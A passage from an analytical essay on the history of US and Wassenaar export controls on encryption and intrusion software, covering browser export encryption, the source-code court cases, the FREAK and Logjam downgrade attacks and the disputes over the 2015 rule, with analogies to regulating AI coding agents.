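A company could try to avoid these rules by selling a program with no encryption but with a place for the customer to add some. Engineers called that place a "socket", or more formally a cryptographic application programming interface. A foreign customer could buy an American email program with a socket and plug in a cipher from elsewhere.

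The State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, claimed control over these programs too. They regarded a socket as giving a program a latent ability to encrypt, although the munitions regulations did not explicitly mention sockets. Companies generally knew about the practice and did not challenge it, but they disliked having to follow an unwritten rule.

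Without some control on sockets, where encryption could be added later, an exporter could have avoided the encryption rules by leaving out the encryption component. But almost any program can be extended, so controlling everything that could accept encryption would have covered most software. Officials instead controlled interfaces built for adding cryptography. When the Commerce Department took over encryption export controls, several companies asked it to relax this policy, but the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) did not. The bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) added "Open Cryptographic Interface" to the regulations' defined terms.

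The socket problem is especially awkward for coding agents because the missing component can be plain instructions, as it was in Karpathy's autoresearch project. A rule based on what an agent could do with the right instructions would cover nearly every capable coding agent, but a rule that ignored this potential would miss autoresearch.

### The browser and the bank certificate

The United States drew one of its lines within the web browser. By 1997, banks wanted customers to check their accounts online, and customers wanted to use the browsers they already had. But exported browsers generally used 40-bit encryption, and the old banking exemption did not suit browsers, because they could open any website.

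Officials already trusted banks more than other foreign buyers. The State Department had usually let them use strong encryption for internal messages, even those unrelated to payments. Banks also had to keep transaction records and had a history of giving them to investigators with legal authority. The government could therefore get much of the information it wanted from the banks, without breaking the encryption or holding the key.

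On 10 June 1997 the Commerce Department granted Microsoft a license that let it include 128-bit encryption in both the domestic and export versions of its internet products. The exported browser would use that encryption only with a bank that held a special digital certificate. Microsoft announced the license two weeks later (Microsoft, 1997), and Netscape, which made the leading rival browser, announced a similar approval the same day (Netscape, 1997). The companies had negotiated for many months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firms Get OK to Export Encryption Software* (1997).

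A digital certificate is a file that identifies a website's owner and carries its issuer's electronic signature. VeriSign issued the special certificates. When Microsoft (1997) released its system in September, more than 20 banks planned to use it, including Wells Fargo in the United States and Inverlat in Mexico.

Suppose a customer in Mexico City used an exported Netscape browser to visit Inverlat's website. The browser and the bank's server began with a "handshake", in which they agreed on how to encrypt their connection. The browser had to list the ciphers it would accept before it received the server's certificate, so it could not yet tell a bank from any other site. *SSL step-up*, a patent by Netscape's engineers Weinstein, Weinstein and Elgamal, describes this problem.

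Netscape's solution was to do the handshake twice:

1. The browser offered only its weak, exportable ciphers, and the two computers set up a weakly encrypted connection.
2. The browser examined the certificate that the server had sent. It looked for a special marker and traced the signatures back to an issuer on a list of approved issuers.
3. If the certificate passed, the browser started a second handshake and offered its strong ciphers too. If it failed, the connection stayed weak.
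4. Only then did the browser and the server exchange the customer's data.

The customer did not have to do anything. If the same customer opened a newspaper's website, the browser would find no special certificate and keep using weak encryption. Netscape built the list of issuers into the browser and gave users no way to edit it, because otherwise anyone could have added an issuer that approved everybody.

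This was an unusual end-user control. Most such controls apply once, when a seller decides whether to ship a product. Here the company could ship the same browser to a very wide public, and the browser checked who ran the server each time it connected. The person using the browser did not need approval. The designers made the control depend on the server operator's identity, rather than the purpose of a message, because software could check only the former. If an approved bank had used its website to discuss football, the browser would have encrypted that strongly too.

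The arrangement depended on Commerce to decide which kinds of organisation qualified, on VeriSign to issue certificates only to them, and on the browser to withhold strong encryption from everyone else. It also depended on users not modifying the software, because every exported copy already contained the strong encryption code. *Server Gated Cryptography*, a set of notes from the University of Cambridge, describes that code as "included but disabled by default".

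Banks suited this kind of control because other laws already defined and regulated them. A similar rule for AI could let the provider of a hosted coding agent offer more functions to approved customers. But the government would first have to decide who qualified, and there is no established category of safe AI researcher comparable to that of licensed banks.

### From banks to nearly everyone

The approved group grew. In July 1997, US companies could already get the certificates for servers inside the United States, and financial institutions could also use them on servers abroad, according to *VeriSign Gets Commerce Dept OK For Issuance Of 128-Bit IDs*, a news item circulated by Farber. VeriSign later won permission to sell them to online merchants, health care organisations, insurers and the overseas subsidiaries of US companies, according to InternetNews' *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit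 Certificates*.

The September 1998 rule turned the treatment of banks into a general policy and separated two kinds of product. Exporters could send general-purpose encryption of any key length to banks and financial institutions in listed countries after a one-time review. These institutions could use it for their own financial business and to communicate with customers, but their customers could not use it to communicate with each other. The bureau also had to define "bank" and "financial institution", since eligibility now depended on those terms.

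Exporters could send software built only for financial transactions to any buyer in all but seven countries, if its design made other uses difficult. The rule gave the example of software that is "highly field-formatted with validation procedures". A payment program might accept only a card number, a date and an amount, which would make it hard to use for sending a letter. The rule could be less strict about who received this software because it could do so little. General-purpose products had no such limit, so the rule restricted who could buy them. Exporters did not need a key-recovery plan for either kind of product.

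The bureau revised the encryption rules again on 31 December 1998, and by January 2000 it had separate policies for banks, health and medical users, online merchants and US subsidiaries. Each new group needed its own definition and conditions. On 16 September 1999 the White House announced a simpler approach, which took effect on 14 January 2000.

The new rule replaced industry-specific policies with a distinction between government and non-government users. After a technical review, companies could export encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government users in any country except the seven that the United States listed as supporting terrorism. Companies could generally start shipping to these users 30 days after the bureau received a complete review request, unless the bureau told them otherwise.

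Foreign governments could also receive "retail" products without a licence. The bureau decided whether a product was retail by looking at what the product did, how many copies the company sold and through which channels, whether buyers could modify it and how much help they needed from the supplier, regardless of key length. Other products still needed a licence if the buyer was a government, and the rule applied the same distinction to services. An internet provider abroad could use any American encryption product to serve the general public, but it needed a licence to run a private network for a government agency.

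## Why did the cryptography line give way, and what survives of it?

By January 2000, American companies could sell encryption of any key length to most private buyers abroad. Computers had become fast enough to break the keys previously allowed for export, foreign companies were selling alternatives, courts were starting to treat source code as speech, and businesses needed strong encryption to trade online. These pressures built up over the same few years, so their separate effects are hard to measure, but each exposed a different weakness in the rules.

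### Faster computers

The 40-bit limit failed publicly in the summer of 1995. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, took an encrypted order that somebody had sent to Netscape's online shop under a made-up name. He found the key by having computers try possible keys one after another. According to the National Research Council, he noted that many people had access to that much computing power.

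Attention then moved to 56-bit DES. RSA Data Security, which sold rival ciphers, offered prizes for breaking it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, won one of these contests in 1998 and shared another in 1999.

| Date | Key | Equipment | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
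| January 1996 | 40-bit | One $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
| 1997 | 56-bit | Many computers working together over the internet | 96 days |
| February 1998 | 56-bit | Tens of thousands of computers on the internet | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit | EFF's purpose-built machine, which cost under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56-bit | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes |

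EFF built its machine to answer US officials who said that breaking one DES message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. The machine was an ordinary PC connected to a large array of custom chips. EFF put its speed at 88 billion keys a second, and Rambus' *DES Key Search*, a page about the machine's design, puts it at more than 92 billion.

At about 90 billion keys a second, trying all 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys would take about 12 seconds. (EFF's chips tested only DES keys, so this figure assumes an equally fast machine for a 40-bit cipher.) There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, so trying them all takes just over nine days. On average, a search finds the key halfway through, but EFF found its key after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key would take about 120 billion billion years.

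Raising the key-length limit by a few bits would not have helped for long. Officials wanted encryption that would stop criminals but not American intelligence agencies, and a limit on key length could distinguish the two only by their computing power. Since each bit doubles the work, an agency with a thousand times a criminal's computing power can break keys only about ten bits longer. As computers became cheaper, criminals would soon be able to break the longest keys that any fixed limit allowed.

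The threshold therefore became outdated in an unusual way. The products it allowed stopped protecting the banks and shops that bought them, but it did not start letting dangerous products through.

### Foreign products

Opponents of the controls also argued that foreign buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere. Export lawyers call this foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get an equivalent product from outside the controlling countries. Trusted Information Systems, a US security company, began surveying encryption products in 1993. By December 1997 it had listed 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated the foreign count to 805 products from 35 countries. The United Kingdom made the most, followed by Germany.

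The totals are less impressive on inspection. Hoffman and colleagues could confirm that 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, used ciphers stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study. The earlier survey relied heavily on brochures, and the company had obtained working copies of fewer than 10% of the products. When the National Research Council read some of the brochures and manuals, it found serious flaws. One British product accepted a key of a single character, and the manual for another foreign product suggested that a user called Bill might choose "billbum". The council had no reason to think that American stand-alone products were better on average, but a product's place on the list clearly did not show that it was equivalent to an American one.

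Most of the foreign products also only encrypted data. American companies built encryption into software that people already used, such as browsers and office programs, and few foreign companies did the same. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported finding no general-purpose foreign software with encryption.

Brokat, a German company, is better evidence of substitution than the totals. It entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's exported browsers. According to a 1998 report by an advisory committee to the Commerce Department, which Hoffman and colleagues reprint, Brokat grew in four years from almost nothing to 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most 10% of its revenue. The controls thus helped a foreign rival win a much larger market than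 the encryption market they covered.

American companies could also help foreigners develop encryption without exporting any. In 1996 RSA Data Security announced that it would fund work by Chinese government scientists on new encryption software. The National Research Council noted that the result might be stronger than anything the company could readily export from the United States. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley 2019) points out that foreign companies could also write their own versions of DES, because the method behind it was public.

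### Source code as speech

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the US government to require permission before somebody publishes. According to Foley, the Justice Department had concluded by 1980 that the existing controls were unconstitutional when applied to publications. Source code was a harder case because a programmer can read it to learn how a cipher works, but a computer can also turn it into a program that encrypts messages.

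Three people challenged the controls in court. One of them, an engineer named Philip Karn, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that came with a disk. The department let him export the book but not the disk, although both contained the same code. In March 1996 a federal court in Washington dismissed his challenge. The judge held that the law did not let courts review the department's decision to put the disk on the munitions list. He also held that, even if the code was speech, the government could restrict it because officials were concerned with what it did rather than the ideas it expressed. An appeals court sent the case back after responsibility for encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, and the 2000 rules made the dispute moot before a final decision.

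Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 because he wanted to publish an encryption algorithm and discuss it at open meetings. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, and later that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. In May 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel agreed with her, because the rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. Their opinion is not binding precedent, because the appeals court withdrew it a few months later so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, and in 2003 the trial court dismissed what remained of the suit.

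Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department said that he could export a chapter of his textbook without a licence but needed one for most of the programs. He lost in 1998, when a trial court held that encryption code was mainly functional. In April 2000 a federal appeals court reversed that decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that courts must consider what the code can do, and that national security could justify some regulation. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules.

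Of the three appeals, only Junger's left a lasting ruling on speech, and it did not strike down the controls. The Supreme Court never decided the issue. Even so, the cases made it risky for the government to keep defending a licensing system for published code. The same free-speech objection would apply to a rule requiring permission to publish instructions for an AI research agent, such as the page of plain English in Karpathy's autoresearch. It would be weaker against a rule about running experiments.

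PGP, an email encryption program by Philip Zimmermann, posed the problem on a larger scale. Zimmermann gave the program away and told people not to use it outside the United States, but someone else posted it on the internet. By 1993 he was under criminal investigation. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The National Research Council thought security officials would not have worried about a couple of copies abroad but might have worried about 20 million. The regulations did not mention the number of users, so officials had to treat a single posting as an export of arms.

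PGP's supporters also used the exemption for printed books. In 1997 its publishers shipped the source code to Europe on paper, and volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The council had defended the distinction between books and disks by arguing that retyping code takes effort and introduces mistakes, which adds one more barrier for an adversary. That argument is reasonable if every user has to retype the code, but here one group did the work and everyone else could download the result.

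### Online trade

Commercial pressure was probably the main influence on when the controls were relaxed. The 40-bit limit stayed in place for years after Doligez broke 40-bit encryption, and foreign products had been on sale throughout. But by the late 1990s, many more businesses wanted to take payments or handle private records over the internet. As this demand grew, the government issued successive exemptions for banks, health care and online merchants.

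American software companies made about half their sales abroad and preferred to sell one version of each product everywhere. The controls therefore weakened encryption inside the United States too, where no law limited its strength. Netscape, for example, sold Americans a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption, but at first the version on its website had to use weak encryption because foreigners could download it. The download was more convenient, so more Americans used the weak version.

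Nobody knew how much the controls cost. One industry group predicted that $3 billion to $6 billion of annual sales of encryption products would be at risk by 2000, plus ten times as much in related computer systems. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum. Lost sales were hard to count because a customer who chose a foreign product might have done so for its encryption, its price or some other reason, and other customers never approached American companies because they expected delays.

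Even so, the uncertain figures helped bring together a broad coalition. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) credits technology companies and public interest groups with forcing the government to abandon its key-recovery conditions. Congress was also considering bills on encryption exports. The Senate Commerce Committee approved one of them, the PROTECT Act, in 1999, but the bill went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The White House announced the new policy itself that September.

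### Weak encryption that outlived the rules

Companies had built the weak "export-grade" options into software around the world, and many never removed them. In 2015, 15 years after the main restrictions ended, researchers found two ways to exploit the options that remained.

The first, FREAK, used the old 512-bit limit on RSA keys, which browsers and servers use to set up an encrypted connection. (RSA keys work differently from cipher keys, so a 512-bit RSA key is weak.) An attack had four steps:

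1. A browser asked a website for a strongly encrypted connection.
2. An attacker between them, for instance on a public wireless network, changed the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
3. The server still supported that option and sent a 512-bit key. Because of a bug, the browser accepted it.
4. The attacker broke the key and could then read or alter the traffic.

Breaking such a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key for a long time, so the attacker could reuse the result. Researchers at the University of Michigan scanned the internet and found that about 37% of encrypted websites with browser-trusted certificates would still supply an export-grade key. Among encrypted sites in the million most popular, about 10% would. Apple's and Google's browsers were among those with the bug.

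Logjam, which researchers published two months later, exploited export-grade settings in Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. The flaw was in the design of the connection protocol, so even a browser without bugs was at risk. About 8.4% of the top million sites were vulnerable, and most vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After about a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

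These percentages count sites that an attacker could have exploited, whether or not anyone did. An attacker also had to get between the browser and the server. But the weak options no longer helped anyone comply with the law, and they endangered Americans as well as foreigners. If a rule led AI companies to build a restricted mode into software that customers install themselves, that mode could be just as hard to remove later.

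### Did the controls buy time?

Although the line gave way in 2000, the controls may still have achieved much of their aim, since intelligence officials had hoped only to slow the spread of strong encryption.

The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption. It reasoned that they had clearly limited sales of American encryption abroad. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and foreign companies had not filled the gap with office programs or browsers of their own. Most people use encryption only if it comes with software they already have, so a free program on the internet, with no company to support it, was a poor substitute for equally strong encryption inside a popular product.

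It is hard to show how much of the delay the controls caused. Few people used encryption even in the United States, where anyone could legally buy it, so low use abroad could have reflected a lack of interest. The council thought the controls and a lack of interest probably both played a part. But the comparison with the United States is imperfect, because the controls had also weakened the products sold there. The FBI told the council that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption at home.

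The delay also did not affect every target. American export rules could not stop major powers from designing their own ciphers, some of them practically unbreakable. The rules would have had more effect on smaller governments, companies and individuals that depended on commercial software.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) take the opposite view in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, writing that the 1999 count of 805 products showed that the controls had done nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. The count cannot show this, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without the controls. It also measures what people could obtain, while the council's argument is about what they used. The evidence is consistent with the controls having delayed everyday use of encryption by some years, with little effect on determined users. Whether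 the delay justified the controls depends largely on what the intelligence agencies learned during it, and most of that is secret.

### The rules today

Encryption controls still exist, but they are much narrower. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, after 2000 officials still reviewed products before sale, companies reported some exports afterwards, and the government could still examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern.

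The old key-length limits survive as the threshold above which the main encryption entry applies. According to BIS's *Key Length*, that entry covers ciphers with keys longer than 56 bits and RSA keys longer than 512 bits. Nearly all modern encryption exceeds these limits, so most products that escape strict control do so for reasons other than key length.

The mass-market rule covers products that are generally available to the public. In December 1998 the Wassenaar states agreed to free such products from control if their keys were no longer than 64 bits. EFF's machine would have needed six and a half years to try every key of that length. A Federal Register (2002) rule extended the American mass-market treatment to longer keys. BIS's *Mass market (Section 740.17)* explains that officials consider the quantity sold, the price, the skill needed to use the product, the sales channels and the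 typical customer. A company can classify many of these products itself and send BIS a report once a year. It must ask BIS to classify others, such as encryption chips and software development kits. Some network infrastructure and digital forensics products cannot qualify at all.

Encryption source code that anyone can get online is generally outside the export regulations. Publishers used to have to email the government first, but BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) ended that requirement for code that uses standard cryptography. BIS expected the change to eliminate about 80% of these notices, according to the trade law firm Barnes Richardson. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* explains that the exemption does not automatically extend to a new program that includes published code, so a company must assess the whole program.

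The "primary function" test exempts products from encryption controls if they use encryption only to support another function. The Wassenaar states agreed on it in December 2009, according to BIS's *Identifying Encryption Items*, and the United States adopted it in June 2010. The main entry now covers products whose primary function is information security, communications, networking or computing, and an extra provision covers encryption components inside other products.

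BIS's *5A002 a.1-a.5* gives examples of what the main entry covers and excludes. The entry covers a chat app and an ordinary laptop. It excludes a vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of soda, because the machine's purpose is to sell drinks. It also excludes an app that lets a garage send customers encrypted messages about their repairs, because the app supports communication only about repairs, and a child's laptop that connects only to a reading site.

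In these examples, the specialised product is exempt and the general-purpose one remains controlled. A rule that exempted coding agents would have to do the reverse, because the coding agent is the general-purpose product and AI research is one of its uses. Legislators therefore could not simply copy the primary function test.

Products that remain under the main entry can often use License Exception ENC. BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* excludes the most heavily restricted destinations, such as Iran and Cuba, from this exception. BIS's *When a license is required* lists other exports that still need an individual licence, including sales of network penetration tools, custom encryption products and unpublished encryption source code to government buyers outside a list of mostly allied countries. Products with an open socket for encryption need a licence for any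 buyer outside those countries, a restriction that has outlasted the key-length limits it was meant to protect.

Companies can follow most of these rules using information they already have, such as whether a product is on general sale, whether its source code is public and what it is mainly for. They usually do not have to find out what each customer will encrypt. But the rules are also easier to follow because the government no longer tries to keep strong encryption from the general public abroad, which was the hardest part of its original aim. It therefore does not need to separate a bank's use of a browser from everybody else's.

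## What did the 2013 rule on intrusion software try to catch, and what else did it catch?

After 2000, governments mostly stopped trying to keep strong encryption from the public abroad. In December 2013 the Wassenaar states turned to the spyware that governments buy to break into people's phones and computers. Spyware has no equivalent of key length to write into a rule, so the states described what the software does inside a machine.

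### The spyware trade

After several Arab governments fell in the uprisings of 2011, their archives showed that Western companies had been supplying them with surveillance technology. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar* (Anderson, 2015), a joint submission with EFF, Human Rights Watch and three other groups, cites press reports that a British firm had offered spyware to Egypt. The French company Amesys had supplied Libya with Eagle, a system for monitoring internet traffic. Muammar Gaddafi's government used it against dissidents and journalists, according to press reports cited by Privacy International (2018), a British charity that campaigned for controls.

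France proposed a control on systems like Eagle, and the United Kingdom proposed one on spyware that takes over individual devices. Wassenaar's members adopted both. Protecting human rights is not an official reason for adding an item to Wassenaar's lists, but Privacy International believes it partly motivated both governments.

The French control was narrow because it covered only systems that performed every function on a list. A system had to analyse traffic on a network the size of a national internet backbone, index what it extracted, search the results for particular people and map their relationships. An office firewall examines traffic but does not do all of that. To prevent sellers from escaping the control by shipping a system in parts, the American version also covered equipment that the exporter intended to combine into a complete system. The French control drew few objections,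 and nearly all of the later dispute concerned the British one.

### The definition, clause by clause

The British control depended on a new term, "intrusion software", which covered only software that met two conditions. The definition appears in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the Federal Register notice in which BIS proposed an American version of the control.

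Under the first condition, the software had to be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures". Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a limited part of the computer, and address space layout randomisation, which puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker cannot easily find them.

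Software met the second condition if it extracted or changed data on the device, or if it modified the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program would carry out instructions from outside. An execution path is the sequence of instructions that a program follows. For example, an attacker might use a flaw in a document reader to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its own.

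A backup program copies data but does not hide from antivirus software, so it meets only the second condition. Spyware that hides itself and records through a phone's microphone meets both.

The drafters also wrote exclusions into the definition:

- debuggers, which let a programmer pause a running program and examine it
- hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine
- tools for reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its original code
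- software that enforces copyright restrictions
- software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover their devices

General notes to the Wassenaar list exempted some other software from control, including anything in the public domain and anything sold through ordinary retail that customers could install without much help.

### Controlling the tools around the malware

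Having defined intrusion software, the Wassenaar states chose not to control it. They controlled the equipment, software and know-how around it.

| Item | Controlled? | American entry |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware on a target's phone, or an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | No | None |
| Systems and equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | Yes | 4A005 |
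| Software specially designed for the same jobs | Yes | 4D004 |
| Software for developing or producing those systems | Yes | 4D001.a |
| Technology for developing, producing or using those systems and that software | Yes | 4E001.a |
| Technology required to develop intrusion software itself | Yes | 4E001.c |

British officials told Privacy International that they had arranged the control this way to protect security researchers and ordinary travellers. Researchers send each other malware samples, often across borders, and a traveller with an infected phone would otherwise have been exporting a controlled item without knowing it.

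The last entry in the table partly undid this protection. A researcher could freely send an attack program abroad but might need a licence to explain how to write one. Malware was also hard to distinguish from its tools in practice. Bratus (2015), a comment to BIS by the Dartmouth computer scientist Sergey Bratus, points out that an "exploit toolkit" may be just a collection of exploits with a few simple scripts for customising them. The collection could need a licence even though none of the individual exploits would.

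### Why behaviour did not separate attack from defence

In October 2014, seven months before BIS proposed the American rule, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security* that the definition described ordinary programming. They said the drafters had confused a technique, altering a program while it runs, with one of its uses. Programmers also use this technique to repair programs, monitor them or add features.

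To repair a server that must run day and night, a patching program finds the faulty code in memory, where address space layout randomisation has put it in an unpredictable place, and redirects the server to corrected instructions. This gets round a protective countermeasure and changes an execution path, as an attacker's program would. An export lawyer noted in Export Law Blog's *BIS Cybersecurity FAQs Reach the Right Result for All the Wrong Reasons* that some automatic updaters also bypass the operating system's checks on new software. BIS said that the rule would not cover updaters, but the lawyer found its reasoning weak.

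Defenders also need to handle real malware. Antivirus companies run captured samples in a sealed environment, exchange messages with them and record what they do. Software built for this purpose is "specially designed" to communicate with intrusion software. Some defensive tools also attack malware directly. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and Cisco had released a tool that attacked a weakness in one piece of ransomware so that victims could recover their files. Bratus argued that such tools met every part of the definition.

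Some of the critics' examples are weaker. Bratus and colleagues wrote that Detours, a Microsoft library for intercepting and changing what other programs do, clearly met the definition. But altering another program was only half of the test. The software also had to be designed to evade detection or defeat a protection, and Detours has many uses that involve neither. The patching program is a better example because getting past the protection is part of its function.

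The exclusions gave limited help because they named whole products, while the definition described operations. Every debugger contains a component that diverts the execution of the program being examined. If a developer released that component on its own, an official might reasonably conclude that it was not a debugger and so not exempt. Bratus and colleagues thought much of the progress in security took place in components like this. A list of exempt products would also omit useful products that nobody had invented yet.

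The phrase "standard execution path" had a deeper problem. A later note, *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015), argued that nothing in a program's code marks one path as standard. A rarely taken path may be a legitimate response to an unusual event. Attackers have also used old features that worked as written, and the developers said only afterwards that they had never meant the features to work that way. The drafters had wanted a technical test that avoided judging anyone's intentions, but deciding whether an execution is standard requires knowing what the attacked program's developers intended.

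The wording also missed some dangerous software. In an FAQ that Bratus reprinted, BIS said the definition would not include malware designed to destroy data or systems. On that reading, the rule could cover a laboratory's tool for studying viruses but not the know-how for writing a destructive one. A court might have disagreed with BIS, since destroying data looks much like modifying it. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) adds that many attacks exploit errors in a program's logic and need no outside instructions.

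A definition of automated AI research based on what the software does would have a similar flaw, because it would also cover the hospital's fine-tuning sweep.

### The American proposal

The European Union put the 2013 controls into effect at the start of 2015. BIS published its own version as a proposal on 20 May 2015 and asked for comments, saying it did not know how the rule would affect business.

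The proposal was stricter than the Wassenaar text because it required a licence for every destination except Canada and removed nearly all the usual exceptions, including the one for software on general sale. British officials had counted on that exception to protect researchers, because they believed almost all security-testing tools were open source or sold without restriction. BIS reasoned that most of these products contained encryption and so did not qualify for the exception anyway. Anderson and the five groups replied that some tools for developing exploits contained no encryption, and that in others the encryption was incidental to the product's purpose.

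BIS also said it would look favourably on applications to export to American companies and their subsidiaries in most countries, to business partners in a listed group of countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would judge other applications case by case, taking human rights into account. It would normally refuse a licence for a product with "rootkit" or "zero-day exploit" capabilities. A rootkit hides inside a computer's operating system, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that defenders do not yet know about.

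BIS regarded those two features as signs that a product was "offensive by design". Bratus answered that some antivirus programs used rootkit techniques, and that whether an exploit counts as zero-day depends on who already knows about the flaw, which a company could not determine by examining its product.

### Three cases

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. Some testers use commercial software that carries out many known attacks automatically. BIS named these products in its proposal as examples of what the rule would cover, and the wording supported this because they generate and deliver intrusion software. Published open-source tools would have stayed outside the export regulations.

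Iván Arce, a co-founder of the security company Core Security Technologies, gave Bratus an example of the likely result. In his example, an American company owns a testing product that its foreign subsidiary wants to use to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. The company would need a licence to send it there, because the proposal had no exception for transfers within a company. Attackers could use the flaw while the subsidiary waited. The head office could run the test remotely instead, but it would probably have to loosen some of the network's defences and might still need a licence. BIS expected to reduce such delays by issuing broad licences, but it had not written them into the rule.

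Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in control software made by a German company. She writes a short program that demonstrates the flaw and sends it to the company privately, with an explanation.

According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a researcher could send a program demonstrating a software flaw without a licence, along with a description of the flaw and its causes. But she might need a licence to explain how to build an attack that reliably got past the software's protections, unless she expected the information to become public. The Electronic Frontier Foundation could not see how she could send a working demonstration without also conveying how to prepare an exploit for delivery, which BIS would control.

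The explanation is often the most useful part of the report. Bratus wrote that a vendor given only the demonstration program tends to block that one program without fixing the underlying fault. Researchers and vendors may also have good reason to keep a report secret, for instance when the software runs industrial equipment that its owners cannot repair quickly. The exemption for published information was therefore least useful for reports that needed to stay secret.

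A spyware company might sell a police force a server that creates spyware, installs it on a suspect's phone, tells it what to record and receives the recordings. The server and its software fit the control entries exactly. The spyware on the phone could be exported without a licence, but the customer would be buying the whole system.

The rule did reach this trade in Europe. In July 2015, internal documents leaked from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company with customers in about 45 countries, including Sudan, Ethiopia and Azerbaijan. According to Privacy International, the documents showed that the company had faced no export restrictions before the new controls, but now believed it needed an individual licence for each sale outside the Wassenaar countries.

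The wording therefore covered the testing product as well as its intended target. The main difference between the two is consent, because the network's owner hired the tester and the phone's owner never agreed to anything, but neither the definition nor the control entries mentioned consent.

Bratus and colleagues proposed regulating that difference directly. They would have replaced the term "intrusion software" with "exfiltration software", meaning software designed to send out data it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or from a user or administrator of the computer. This definition is closer to the harm, because spyware is of little use unless the data reaches the people spying. An official could also check part of it by looking for a screen that asks for permission. But a penetration tester's permission usually comes from a contract, and examining the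 software would not reveal it.

### The comments and the contest

The docket for the proposal lists 264 comments, and the Bureau of Industry and Security later put the total at almost 300. According to the bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021), commenters had three main complaints: the entries were too broad and described the intended items inaccurately, the licensing burden would fall on legitimate security work, and the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple research. Google warned of a "significant negative impact on the open security research community", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*.

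American law on deemed exports made the last complaint more serious. Bratus supervised foreign graduate students and often worked with companies under confidentiality agreements. Because his group could not publish everything it learned from those companies, he feared it would need licences for ordinary conversations in the laboratory. Trainers at security conferences had the same worry about paid classes with foreign students.

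Hewlett-Packard's withdrawal from a hacking contest in Japan is evidence of an actual effect, whereas comments on the proposal were predictions, many of them from companies with products to sell. At the contest, Mobile Pwn2Own, researchers win prizes for breaking into phones, and the sponsor passes the flaws to the manufacturers. HP's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports such flaws, pulled out of the event planned for Tokyo in November 2015. The company blamed the difficulty of getting "real-time import/export licenses", according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, and had reportedly spent more than $1 million researching the rules. Trend Micro's *HP Pulls Out of Hacking Contest, Citing Changes to Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that HP was concerned about the immediate transfer of research from the contestant to HP and then to the manufacturer.

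HP was responding to Japan's version of the controls, so the stricter terms that BIS had proposed cannot have been the whole problem. The organiser called the contest the first research casualty of the new wording, though he planned to go ahead without HP (Ruiu, 2015, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12): PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar*). The Zero Day Initiative later announced that the contest would return to Tokyo in November 2017, with more than $500,000 in prizes (Gorenc, 2017, *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo*), a month before the Wassenaar states published an exemption for reporting flaws. Such a contest was therefore possible under the original wording, but that wording had made one large company too cautious to take part.

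### A narrower control, or none?

Some security researchers wanted governments to repeal the intrusion-software controls altogether. Human-rights groups that had campaigned for the controls agreed that the American proposal was too broad, but they still wanted governments to require licenses for spyware exports.

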